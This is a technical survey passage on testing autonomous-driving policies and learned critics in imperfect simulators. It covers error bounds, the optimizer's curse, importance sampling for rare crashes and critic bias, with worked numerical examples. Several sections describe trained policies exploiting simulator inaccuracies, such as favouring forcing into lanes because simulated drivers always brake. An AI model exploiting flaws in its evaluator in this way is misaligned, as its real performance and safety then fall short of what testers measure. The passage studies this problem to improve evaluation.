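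Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, derived an upper bound on simulator error that a tester can approximate from recorded drives. The bound still depends on the largest possible return, and they found it too loose to use as a correction.

### The version for failure probability

For crashes, treat a crash as a state that the car never leaves. Whether the car has crashed within H steps then depends only on its state at step H. The real and the simulated drive begin in the same state, so their distributions coincide at the start. At each step, at least a share 1 − e of the probability they still have in common stays in common, which is the same argument that Lobel and Parr use for value. After H steps the two distributions share at least (1 − e)ᴴ, so the probabilities of a crash differ by at most

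|p_real − p_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ H × e

For H = 100 and e = 0.001, the limit is 0.1. A simulated crash rate of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with any real rate from zero to about 10%, so the limit doesn't establish whether the real rate is close to 1 in 1,000. Over the 40 seconds of the running example, the limit is still 4%. To guarantee that the real rate is within 1 in 10,000 of the simulated rate over 40 seconds, e would have to be at most 2.5 in a million.

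A simulator can reach the limit by leaving out one hazard, so a sharper proof would not help much. If that hazard causes a crash with probability 0.001 per second, the real crash probability over 100 seconds is 9.5%, and the simulated one can be zero. Omissions of this size are easy to make. In the traffic model that Corso and colleagues used, a car slows severely with probability 0.001 per step, so deleting severe slowdowns for one car would change the distribution of its next state by only 0.001. Such omissions are also hard to detect, because by the zero-crash rule it takes about 3,000 observations of the same situation without the event to rule out a probability of 0.001.

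An extra assumption can tighten the limit here too. Suppose the simulator's errors only swap next states whose simulated crash probabilities differ by at most 0.002. The limit for H = 100 and e = 0.001 then falls from 0.1 to 0.0002, which is small enough to be useful. But this assumption excludes the error that safety testers worry about most, where the simulator shows safe driving and the real car crashes.

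### More rollouts narrow the interval around the wrong value

The difference between an average return and the real value has two parts:

Ḡ − V_real = (Ḡ − V_sim) + (V_sim − V_real)

Running more drives shrinks Ḡ − V_sim and leaves V_sim − V_real as it was.

Suppose the simulator omits a hazard that causes a crash with probability 0.001 in each second of real driving, and that the simulated car never crashes. The simulated car receives an average reward of 0.8 per second, so with a discount factor of 0.95 per second its value is 16. Its returns have a standard deviation of 2. The real car receives the same average reward until it crashes, so its value is 0.8/(1 − 0.95 × 0.999), or 15.70.

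A typical 95% interval from 100 simulated drives runs from 15.61 to 16.39 and contains the real value. With 400 drives it runs from 15.80 to 16.20 and excludes it. With 10,000 drives it runs from 15.96 to 16.04, and the real value lies more than seven half-widths from the centre. The crash estimate is much worse. After 10,000 simulated drives of 40 seconds without a crash, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the simulated crash probability is below 0.03%. The real crash probability is 3.9%, about 130 times that limit.

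A tester who has a limit B on simulator error can widen the interval by B on each side. For e = 0.001, Lobel and Parr's formula gives B = 0.37. The half-width is then 0.57 for 400 drives and 0.41 for 10,000, so the extra 9,600 drives reduce it by only 0.16.

Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a policy's value from data recorded under a different policy, and give an interval that allows for changes in the environment. They point out that earlier intervals for this problem assume an unchanged environment. The ends of their interval are the policy's lowest and highest values over all environments within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. Choosing that distance for a simulator requires knowing roughly how wrong the simulator is.

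More data does not necessarily correct a simulator's errors. Hanna and colleagues fitted models to recorded runs of a toy task, in which an agent steers between cliffs, and used the models to compute a lower bound on a policy's value. One type of model could not represent the true motion, so its bound quickly settled too low and did not improve with more data. In that task the error only made the bound loose, but they warn that an error in the other direction would make it unsafe.

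### Shared error

A critic's error relative to the real world is (critic − V_sim) + (V_sim − V_real), where V_sim and V_real are the policy's values in the simulator and in the real world. Rollouts in the simulator where the critic was trained measure only the first term, critic − V_sim.

In the example with the missing hazard, a critic that predicts 16.0 passes the check against 10,000 rollouts, even though its prediction and the rollout average are both 0.3 too high for the real road. A critic that predicted the correct value, 15.7, would fail. A safety critic that predicts a crash probability near zero agrees with its rollouts, but its estimate is almost four percentage points too low for the real road.

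Bounds can fail in the same way. A learned lower bound of 15.8 on value passes the check because it is below the simulated value of 16, but it is false in the real world. Slack gives some protection here, although it otherwise counts against a bound. A lower bound at least B below the simulated value also holds in the real world, so with B = 0.37, any lower bound up to about 15.6 is guaranteed to hold. By the same argument, an upper bound on the 40-second crash probability would have to be at least 3.9%, which is too loose to be much use for a car whose crash rate is supposed to be one in a thousand drives.

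### Choosing the policy with the best simulated score

Simulator error does more damage when the tester uses simulated scores to choose among policies. Suppose 100 policies all have a real value of 15, and the simulator's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The highest simulated value will average 16.25. With 10 policies it would average 15.77, and with 1,000 it would average 16.62. The policy with the highest score is simply the one whose value the simulator overestimates most. Sampling error also inflates the highest score, but a new batch of rollouts for the chosen policy removes that inflation. It doesn't remove the simulator's error, which recurs in every batch.

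This effect is known as the *optimizer's curse*, but selection still helps. If real values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 policies is on average 0.89 better than a typical one, and its score overstates its real value by an average of 0.89. A perfect simulator would on average find a policy 1.25 better than a typical one.

Training is a far more intense form of selection, since it searches an enormous number of policies for one with a high simulated return. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that forces its way into their lane, training will favour policies that force their way in. The version of the lemma that averages over visited states gives a weaker assurance here than it seems to, because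 training changes which states the policy visits. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) cites work going back to 2012 on policies that exploit inaccuracies in learned models.

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value. They prove that finding this policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for each step is a critic's measure of the simulator's error in that step.

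By the simulation lemma, the simulator may understate the value of the truly best policy by up to B and overstate the value of the chosen policy by up to B. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator therefore loses at most 2B in the real world compared with the truly best policy. This bound is 0.75 for e = 0.001 and 6.4 for e = 0.01.

Pessimistic faults, which make a good action look bad, are harder to notice than optimistic ones. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, describes a grid world where the only way to the reward is a gate in a row of obstacles. The simulator is wrong about just one action in one state, because it has an obstacle where the gate should be. Every policy therefore scores zero in the simulator, and the learner has to try the real obstacles one by one, as if it had no simulator. Driving on a real road tends to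 expose an optimistic fault that a policy exploits, but a pessimistic fault keeps the policy from trying the action concerned, so its real drives provide no data to correct the fault. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, analyse this problem for shops that order stock, where a shop that sells out doesn't learn whether a larger order would also have sold.

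### When a wrong simulator still ranks policies correctly

A tester who only wants to know which of two policies is better can tolerate a large simulator error, provided it is nearly the same for both. Write b for a policy's real value minus its simulated value. For policies 1 and 2,

real lead of policy 1 = simulated lead of policy 1 + (b₁ − b₂)

Let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts by which the simulator overstates the values of two policies. The simulator is certain to rank the policies correctly when the difference between their simulated values is larger than |b₁ − b₂|. For example, if it overstates every policy's value by 2, b₁ − b₂ is zero and the ranking is correct.

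A second policy earns 0.79 per second and has a simulated value of 15.8 in the same simulator, which omits the hazard. If both cars face the hazard equally, the first policy's real value is 15.70 and the second's is 15.51, so the simulator still ranks them correctly. If the first policy's faster car follows other traffic more closely and faces twice the hazard, its real value drops to 15.41 and the second policy is better.

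Ariq and Ahmad work out when the errors cancel. They split the simulator's error in each step into a part c that is common to both policies and a remainder that is specific to each. If the remainders are at most ε₁ and ε₂, then

|b₁ − b₂| ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂ + (range of c) × (distance between visits))/(1 − γ)

where the distance between visits is the total variation distance between the states and actions that the two policies encounter. A constant common error has a range of zero and drops out completely. Suppose the common error lies between 0 and 0.02 per step, the remainders are at most 0.001, and the distance between visits is 0.1. The limit is then 0.08. Bounding the two errors separately and adding them would give 0.84, so a simulated lead of 0.1 settles the order by the new limit and means nothing by the old one.

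To test the idea, Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies for each of two simulated locomotion tasks and ranked them using a learned model of the task. They treated the original physics simulation as the real world. The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the simulation's, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.96 in one task and 0.80 in the other. Their formula suggests that closely related policies should be easiest to rank. This held in the walking task, where the model misordered 4.4% of pairs from the same training run and 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. But in the running task, errors cancelled least between policies from the same run, so relatedness doesn't reliably predict how easy policies are to rank.

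The optimizer's curse also appeared in only one of the two tasks. When the pool grew from 8 to 32 candidates, the loss from picking the top-ranked policy nearly doubled in walking and shrank in running. Further training of ten policies per task inside the frozen model lowered their real returns but on average did not raise their predicted returns, so the policies did not learn to exploit the model's errors. The study is an unreviewed preprint, and neither task involves driving. Results with robot arms vary just as much. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports the right order in 8 of 9 comparisons, while *AnyRank* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between simulated and real performance on one task.

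Misordering two policies matters more when their real performance differs more. Ordinary rank correlation ignores the size of that difference, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses a measure that weights each misordered pair by it. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) proposes ranking policies by their worst expected score over small distortions of the simulated outcomes. It proves, under its own assumptions about the simulator's errors, that this improves the chance of a correct order, but it does not establish the size of the improvement or how large the distortions should be.

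Simulation alone is not enough to compute the limit on |b₁ − b₂|, because the limit depends on the real transition probabilities. Ariq and Ahmad use the model to choose which policies to compare first, but they discard a policy only on the evidence of real trials. Certifying a winner this way takes many real trials. With the largest number they allowed, they could do so in 13% of cases in the running task and in none in the walking task.

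Ranking policies by crash probability is harder than ranking them by value because the differences are so small. Suppose policy A crashes in 0.1% of simulated 40-second drives and policy B in 0.2%, and the simulator omits a crash hazard of 0.001 per second. If A faces the full hazard on the road and B faces 10% less of it, their real crash probabilities are 4.0% and 3.7%, which reverses the simulator's ranking.

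## Experiments on estimating rare crashes with fewer rollouts

Plain Monte Carlo needs about 100,000 drives to precisely estimate a crash probability of 1 in 1,000, because nearly all of them end safely. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous drives more often than they occur in ordinary traffic, then giving each of them less weight in the average.

### The formula

Let P(x) be the ordinary probability of a scenario x, such as a particular arrangement of traffic, and Q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. If C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n drives is

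p̂ = (1/n) × the sum over all n drives of W(x)C, with W(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

If f(x) is the chance of a crash in scenario x, the expected value of one term is the sum over all scenarios of Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) × f(x). Q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of P(x)f(x), which is the ordinary crash probability. So the estimate is unbiased as long as Q is above zero wherever a crash is possible.

Suppose a lorry ahead of the car brakes hard while both neighbouring lanes are full in 1% of drives. The car crashes in 10% of these drives and never crashes otherwise, so its crash probability is 1 in 1,000. A tester who creates this situation in half of all drives weights each crash by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The variance of one weighted outcome is then 0.000019, compared with 0.000999 for an ordinary drive, so 1,900 weighted drives estimate the crash probability as precisely as 99,900 ordinary ones.

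### When the sampler misses a type of crash

In a variant of this example, one ordinary drive in 1,000 also has debris on the road, which the tester doesn't know about and which always causes a crash. The true crash probability therefore doubles to 2 in 1,000. The tester's sampler produces debris in only 1 drive in 100,000, so each debris crash gets a weight of 100.

About 98% of batches of 1,900 drives contain no debris. The estimates from these batches centre on 1 in 1,000, half the true probability, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate, so the usual confidence interval excludes the true value. In the remaining 2%, a single debris crash adds 100/1,900 to the estimate and raises it to about 5%. The average over all possible batches equals the true probability, but a tester who runs one batch will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low. If the sampler never produced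 debris, the estimate would be biased, and running more drives would not remove the bias.

A common check is whether the weights average about 1, their expected value. It doesn't detect the error here, because leaving out the debris lowers the average weight by only 0.001, while chance moves it by about 0.02 in a batch of this size.

### Learning which starting conditions are dangerous

Uesato and colleagues used a learned failure predictor to choose the starting conditions. In their TORCS experiment, each scenario is a track defined by 12 numbers that give the positions and curvatures of waypoints. The car drives until it hits a wall or reaches 3,600 steps. Training on tracks with sharper turns had already cut its failure probability about 20-fold, and choosing the most likely action at every step, instead of sampling one, had roughly halved it. The five trained agents' crash rates ranged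 from one in 200 episodes to one in 2,700.

Such an agent crashes too rarely to provide a good training set for a predictor, but earlier versions crashed more often, and the training run had recorded those crashes. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 training episodes and fitted a small neural network that predicts a crash from the track and the stage of training. This took about five minutes. The method assumes that weaker versions crash on the same kinds of track as the final agent. They needn't crash equally often, because a predictor that is ten times too high on every track produces the same Q as a correct one.

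The sampling rule uses a square root. A track on which the car is 100 times as likely to crash should come up 10 times as often, relative to its ordinary frequency. The choice of Q affects the variance only through the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum is smallest when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x)

Sampling tracks in proportion to f rather than its square root would leave too few drives for the many safer tracks, so their occasional crashes would carry large weights. If the track alone determined whether the car crashed, f would always be 0 or 1, and taking the square root would change nothing.

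To apply the rule, the program draws tracks from the ordinary distribution, keeps each with probability √g(x), where g is the predictor's output, and drives only on the tracks it keeps. Each crash counts as 1/√g(x). The program multiplies the average over those tracks by the mean of √g over a large separate sample of tracks, which requires no driving.

An inaccurate predictor changes the variance but not the expected value, provided that g is never zero. The mean square of a weighted outcome is

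(average of √g) × (average of f/√g)

with both averages over ordinary tracks. It becomes very large only if g is far below f somewhere, as with the debris. Predicting too much danger on some tracks wastes drives but doesn't create huge weights. Uesato and colleagues expect their predictor to err in this safer direction, because it learned from weaker agents. They also allow an exponent other than 1/2, and a smaller one gives some protection when the predictor is too low.

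They tested the estimator by repeating the whole evaluation many times and counting how often the estimate came within a factor of 3 of the true rate, which they took from 5 million plain episodes. To come that close in 95% of repetitions, the estimator needed 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it, about 15 times as many. In a second task, where a simulated humanoid has to stay standing, it needed 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it.

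Uesato and colleagues take these results as evidence that the predictor covers all the ways of failing, since neglecting one would greatly increase the variance. This is only partly convincing, because a factor of 3 is a loose target. Plain sampling meets it once a batch contains about five crashes on average, and a sampler that missed half of all crashes would usually return half the true rate and still meet the target. However, Uesato and colleagues report a similar advantage at stricter and looser tolerances, which makes it less likely that the predictor misses a large share of crashes.

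Finding a single crash is much easier than estimating the crash rate, because a search can concentrate on one weakness while an estimate has to account for all of them. To find one, the program drew 1,000 tracks, drove only on the one with the highest predicted danger, and repeated this until the car crashed. Across the five agents, this took a median of 5 episodes (1.1 minutes), compared with 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) for random testing. Replaying tracks that had caused crashes in training found no crashes in the driving task, because fewer than 20 of those tracks could occur in the test distribution and the final agents handled them all.

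As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of rollouts. Choosing between two estimates after seeing one introduces a small bias, but it is upward, because the rule discards the plain estimate in batches where it tends to be low.

### Learning from near misses

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) replaces the crash label with a continuous score, the shortest time to collision during the drive, and estimates the probability that this score falls below a threshold. The method doesn't need earlier versions of the policy. The simulator reproduces about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California with realistic images. The tested car shares the road with five others, controlled by neural networks trained on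 recorded traffic. A scenario consists of the starting positions, headings and speeds of the cars, plus 404 network weights that determine how the other drivers behave.

Their sampler learns by the *cross-entropy method*. It starts from ordinary traffic and simulates a batch of drives. The program then selects the most dangerous drives, for example the worst 1%, and adjusts the sampler to produce more scenarios like them, using importance weights to correct for how the drives were sampled. Repeating this produces more and more dangerous traffic. Each drive has a score, so the program can learn from near misses before any drive scores below the final threshold. Uesato and colleagues argue that this would not work with their yes-or-no failure signal. In the highway simulations, the learned sampler boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster.

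O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling, measured by the number of dangerous events found in a given number of drives. The variance does not fall by the same factor, because the events have unequal weights. For a driving policy that relied mainly on lidar, they report variance reductions of 2 to 16 times. But at the loosest threshold for which they list estimates, 100,000 weighted drives had a slightly larger standard error than 100,000 plain ones.

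These figures also exclude the drives used to learn the sampler. For the lidar policy, this took 100 rounds of 5,000 drives, or 500,000 in total, five times as many as the final estimate used. For a test of one policy at one threshold, these extra drives could cancel the saving.

To check the lidar results, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 1.3 million plain drives. At the strictest threshold, the weighted estimate was 2.0 dangerous drives per 100,000 (standard error 0.9), and the plain estimate was 1.2 (standard error 0.3). The two estimates agree within their standard errors, though neither is precise.

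The evidence is weaker for the second policy, which drives from camera images. Its simulations ran about 15 times slower, and the plain estimate used only 50,000 drives. The weighted estimate was lower than the plain one at all four thresholds, by 1.1 to 2.5 times their combined standard error. All four comparisons use the same drives, so chance could explain the pattern. A sampler that missed some type of dangerous event would also produce it. O'Kelly and colleagues call the weighted estimate better calibrated because its variance is lower, but missing a type of event also makes the observed variance too low.

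### Why weights explode over long drives

The samplers above make their choices once, before the drive begins. A tester who also wants to control what other cars do during the drive has to correct for every change. If u₁, u₂, … are the manoeuvres of the other cars and s₁, s₂, … the states in which they make them, the weight of a drive is a product over all its steps:

W = P(u₁|s₁)/Q(u₁|s₁) × P(u₂|s₂)/Q(u₂|s₂) × …

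Suppose a lorry brakes hard with probability 0.01 in each second and the tester raises this to 0.1. The mean square of the weight for one second is 0.01²/0.1 + 0.99²/0.9, or 1.09. Over 40 independent seconds, the mean square grows to 1.09⁴⁰, or about 31, although the average weight is still 1. With five such lorries, it reaches about 30 million. Most drives then have tiny weights, and a few drives with very large weights dominate the estimate.

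Most of this variation is unnecessary. Suppose hard braking can cause a crash only in one particular second, while the car is changing lanes, and that braking hard in that second causes a crash 10% of the time. If the tester raises the braking probability only in that second, the variance is a tenth of that of plain sampling. Raising it in all 40 seconds makes the variance almost three times that of plain sampling, because the other 39 seconds add random variation to the weight without causing any crashes.

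### Controlling traffic with a learned failure probability

The ideal sampler would change each step by exactly the right amount. Corso and colleagues derive it for simulators in which random disturbances to the other cars are the only source of chance. Let v(s) be the failure probability from state s, and s′ the state that disturbance x leads to. The sampler draws x with probability

Q(x|s) = P(x|s) × v(s′)/v(s)

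The weight of each step is then v(s)/v(s′). When the weights are multiplied over a whole drive, the intermediate terms cancel and leave v(s₀)/v(s_N), where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. Every drive ends in a crash, where v is 1, so the weight of every drive is v(s₀), the number the tester wanted. One drive would therefore give the exact answer, but the tester would already have to know v.

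Corso and colleagues approximate v by *scene decomposition*. On their grid of positions and speeds, each car has 900 possible states, so a scene with two cars has 810,000 and one with five cars has about 590 trillion. They therefore calculate a separate failure probability for the tested car paired with each of the other four cars. A neural network combines the four results, using weights that depend on the situation, and adds its own estimate.

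The network learns by Monte Carlo evaluation. The program simulates drives with the current approximation of v. For each state visited, it records 0 if the drive ended safely and the product of the remaining step weights if it ended in a crash. The program then fits the network to these recorded values by least squares, because their expected value is the failure probability. Better predictions lead to more crashes in the next round of drives, which give the network more to learn from.

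In the five-car scene, 22.2% of drives crashed when the learned values guided sampling, compared with 0.11% under plain sampling and 0.27% under the cross-entropy method. With exact failure probabilities, every drive from a state where a crash is possible would end in one, which suggests that the learned values were still rough. Corso and colleagues also let only one car deviate at each step, which cut the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28 but ruled out crashes that require two cars to deviate at once. They counted the crashes they found and left a low-variance estimate of the crash probability to future work, so the 200-fold increase in crashes does not measure a speed-up in estimation. They also did not check the learned probability against plain rollouts.

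### Changing the traffic only at critical moments

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) kept the weights under control by making only sparse changes to ordinary traffic. Its sampler used handcrafted rules, which *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced with a trained neural network.

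In the later system, the other cars normally choose their manoeuvres with the frequencies found in recorded driving. At selected moments, one of them may make an adversarial move, such as cutting in front of the tested car, with a probability that the network sets. The network's training reward is zero after a safe drive. After a crash, it is minus the product of two importance weights, one for the sampler being trained and one for the sampler that collected the data. The average reward is therefore higher when the variance of the crash estimate is lower.

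Standard reinforcement learning learned almost nothing from such rare crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every moment when a crash was not possible in the near term and joined the remaining moments, an approach they call *dense* learning. In a simpler experiment, where the network only had to provoke as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Training succeeded on the remaining steps but made no progress on the full data.

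The training data also affected the estimate's accuracy. When the data came from the network's own current sampler, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished sampler underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting all the data with a fixed sampler.

They measured the saving by the number of drives needed for a 90% interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Simulated road | Plain drives | Accelerated drives | Speed-up |
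|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

The drive counts exclude training, but a tester can reuse the trained sampler for several cars. Without retraining, the same sampler was about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling for a second driving policy. These speed-ups are much larger than the 15-fold speed-up that Uesato and colleagues measured, partly because the crashes were much rarer. The car on the short highway crashed about once in 6 million drives, which leaves far more room for improvement than a crash rate of once in a few thousand.

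To verify their method, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain drives on the short highway and compared them with 3.15 million accelerated ones. After weighting, the two sets matched, within the precision of the test, in overall crash rate, the rates of different crash types, and the distributions of crash severity and near misses.

They also tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. The crash estimates reached the target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while plain sampling would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million. Nobody could run that many track tests, so these two estimates can't be checked against plain sampling.

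### Changing the tested car's own actions

The tester can also leave the traffic alone and change how often the tested car takes each action, then weight the rewards to correct for the change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, an extended version of a 2024 conference paper, derived which actions such a data-collecting policy should favour. If π is the policy under test and G the return after taking action a in state s, their rule is

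μ(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s) × √(average of G² given s and a)

This choice minimizes the variance if the car returns to π from the next step on. If the averages are exact, following μ at every step never gives a higher variance than plain sampling. For an undiscounted crash probability, G is 0 or 1, so G² equals G and its average is the failure probability. The rule then becomes the square-root rule of Uesato and colleagues, applied to actions instead of tracks.

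The average of G² obeys its own Bellman equation, with reward 2rq − r², where r is the ordinary reward and q is the expected return after the action. Standard methods for training critics can therefore learn it from recorded data by fitting q first and then the average of G². The estimate remains unbiased even if both fits are poor, as long as μ can still take every action that matters. When the fits are nearly right, the guaranteed saving at each step falls only by an amount proportional to the square of the relative error.

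Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots but not on driving. Across five tasks, it took 35 to 81 episodes to match the accuracy of 100 plain episodes, while two earlier methods took 89 to 103. These savings of 19% to 65% are much smaller than those for rare crashes, but returns in these tasks don't depend on one event in a million. In a grid world with 27,000 states, the method needed 540 steps to match 1,200 plain steps, and 420 with twice as much recorded data.

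This approach cannot help if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, as the TORCS agents did when Uesato and colleagues tested them. Such a policy has no other actions to favour, so the tester has to change the starting conditions or the traffic instead. Long drives are also still a problem. Liu and colleagues weight each reward only for the actions that came before it, which removes some unnecessary variation, but the reward for a crash at the end of a drive is still multiplied by all the earlier weights.

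### When an accelerated estimate can replace plain rollouts

An accelerated estimate is a reasonable reference for a learned estimate when the same sampler has agreed with plain rollouts on a similar policy in the same simulated traffic. This check is stronger when the plain rollouts include more failures.

| Experiment | Plain drives | Failures among them | Standard error of the plain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
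| Uesato and colleagues, driving | 5 million | at least 1,600 | at most 2.5% |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, lidar policy, strictest threshold | 1.3 million | about 16 | 25% |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, camera policy, strictest threshold | 50,000 | about 6 | 41% |
| Feng and colleagues, 400 m highway | 234 million | about 37 | 16% |

Only Uesato and colleagues' driving experiment had a precise reference. Feng and colleagues compared about 10,000 weighted crashes with 37 plain ones, so the small number of plain crashes limited the precision of the comparison. If their sampler had missed a type of crash that makes up 10% of the total, the difference in the overall rate would have been well within the error of the plain estimate.

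Once plain rollouts have confirmed one accelerated method, it can serve as the reference for another. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) first compares three driving policies' crash rates in ordinary traffic with their rates in an earlier adversarial environment, then uses that environment as the reference for a new one that adapts during testing. This avoids a second very large batch of plain rollouts, but comparing the two environments will not reveal a type of crash that both neglect.

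Mixing in plain drives gives some protection by limiting the weights. If a tenth of all drives come from ordinary traffic and the tester uses the combined distribution as Q, no weight can exceed 10. A debris crash in the earlier example would then have a weight of 9 instead of 100. But 81% of batches of 1,900 drives would still contain no debris, and a strict guarantee would take more drives than plain sampling. Without the debris, an empirical Bernstein interval of plus or minus 0.0005 would take about 217,000 mixed drives, compared with about 70,000 plain drives, because the weights raise the range of outcomes from 1 to 10.

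Importance sampling cannot reduce the number of drives needed to rule out a hazard the tester has not thought of. By the zero-crash rule, putting an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of an unknown type of crash takes about 30,000 plain drives without one. An accelerated estimate can be very precise for known hazards, but the limit on unknown ones still depends on the number of plain drives.

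The predictor that chooses the drives should also be separate from the critic under test. Suppose a safety critic correctly predicts the danger from the braking lorry but predicts none from debris, so its average prediction is 1 in 1,000 when the true crash probability is 2 in 1,000. If the tester also uses this critic to choose drives, the sampler will rarely produce debris, and the accelerated estimate will usually be about 1 in 1,000, which wrongly appears to confirm the critic's prediction. A false learned upper bound of 1.5 in 1,000 would pass the same test.

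## Experiments that compare critics with rollouts

Uesato and colleagues used a learned failure predictor only to choose which tracks to drive on, so its errors increased the number of drives needed without biasing the estimate. A critic's errors matter more because its prediction is itself the estimate of value or crash probability. Experimenters measure these errors as *bias*, the critic's prediction minus the average return of rollouts from the same state. A positive bias means that a value critic's estimates are too optimistic and a crash critic's are too pessimistic.

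### Why critics err

Suppose the car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and in some state all five actions have a true value of 14. Each of the critic's five predictions has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Many training methods update the critic from the action with the highest prediction. That prediction is 15.16 on average, even though the prediction for each action is unbiased. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to actions instead of policies.

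Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give the general argument. They write each prediction as the true value Q(a) plus an error ε(a) with mean zero. By Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations:

E[max over a of (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≥ max over a of Q(a)

If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the excess is at most σ√(2 ln m) for m actions. With five actions this limit is 1.79σ, and the actual excess is 1.16σ when all five are equally good. If one action is better than the rest by many times σ, the excess almost disappears, because the errors rarely change which action is chosen. Li and colleagues study teams, so m is the number of combinations of actions. Ten cars with five actions each have about 9.8 million combinations, which raises the limit to 5.67σ.

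A policy network trained to pick actions that the critic rates highly will drift towards those the critic overrates, even without an explicit maximum over actions.

Learning from its own predictions then spreads the bias from state to state, because an overestimate at the next state raises the training target for this one. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1 but occurs in every state. Taking the maximum adds 0.116 per step, and the bias B settles where

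B = 0.95 × (B + 0.116)

which gives 2.2. With a standard deviation of 1, the same equation gives 22, more than the largest possible return of 20. Training is usually less extreme than this, since actions differ in value and a network averages out some of the noise across similar states.

Critics can predict impossible values. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a language model on mathematical problems with a critic that predicted the chance of a correct answer. Some of the critic's predictions fell outside the range from 0 to 1 until they restricted its output to that range. A tester can catch this kind of error without running any rollouts.

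Two older remedies for overestimated values are still widely used. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced Double DQN in 2016. It picks the next action with one network and scores it with another, so an error that made an action look good is less likely to inflate its score. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced TD3 in 2018. It trains two critics and learns from the lower of their predictions. Both teams compared predictions with the policies' actual returns, in Atari games for Double DQN and simulated robots for TD3, and both found that the methods they were trying to improve overestimated value.

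### Bias at one state

Suppose a critic predicts 14.0 for some state, and the returns of 139 rollouts from that state average 12.6 with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the mean is 3/√139, or about 0.25. The critic's estimate is therefore about 1.4 too high, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.9.

A single rollout would have been nearly useless here. If the returns are roughly normal, 32% of them are above 14.0, so about one single-rollout test in three would make the critic's estimate look too low.

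Squared errors against single returns are just as hard to interpret. A perfect critic, which predicts 12.6, would still have a root-mean-square error of 3. The critic that predicts 14.0 would have an error of √(3² + 1.4²), or 3.3, so a serious bias raises the error by only a tenth. When the critics are compared with averages of 139 rollouts, the expected errors are 0.25 for the perfect critic and 1.42 for the biased one.

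One return per state is enough to measure average bias over many states, because the noise averages out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, it contributes 3/√900, or 0.1, to the standard error over 900 states. An average bias near zero is still weak evidence that the critic is accurate in any particular state, because errors of opposite sign cancel.

### A map of pedestrian risk in CARLA

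Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, built the kind of reference needed to test a safety critic for driving. In their scenario, set in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, a parked truck hides pedestrians until they step into the road. The pedestrians appear at random times and cross at 1 m/s. The car holds its initial speed until it sees a pedestrian, then brakes.

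Repeated drives of up to 10 seconds were run from each starting position and speed on a grid of 2 metres by 0.5 m/s, and the share without a collision was recorded. As expected, the resulting map shows that the car is safer when it starts slower and farther away.

Wang and colleagues used their map of simulated safety probabilities to control the car, not to test a critic. A new controller looks up the probability for the car's current position and speed. If it is below a chosen target, the controller changes the speed to raise the probability. Wang and colleagues note that a learned risk estimate could replace the simulated one. The map would then be the natural reference for checking the learned estimate, cell by cell.

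Such a test would need the number of drives per cell, which Wang and colleagues don't report, so the map's sampling error is unknown. With 100 drives per cell, a safety probability of 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. The controller also uses the map's slope, and the difference between two such cells would have a standard error of about 4 points. A critic trained on the new controller would also need a new map, because the existing one describes the car with the simple cruise controller.

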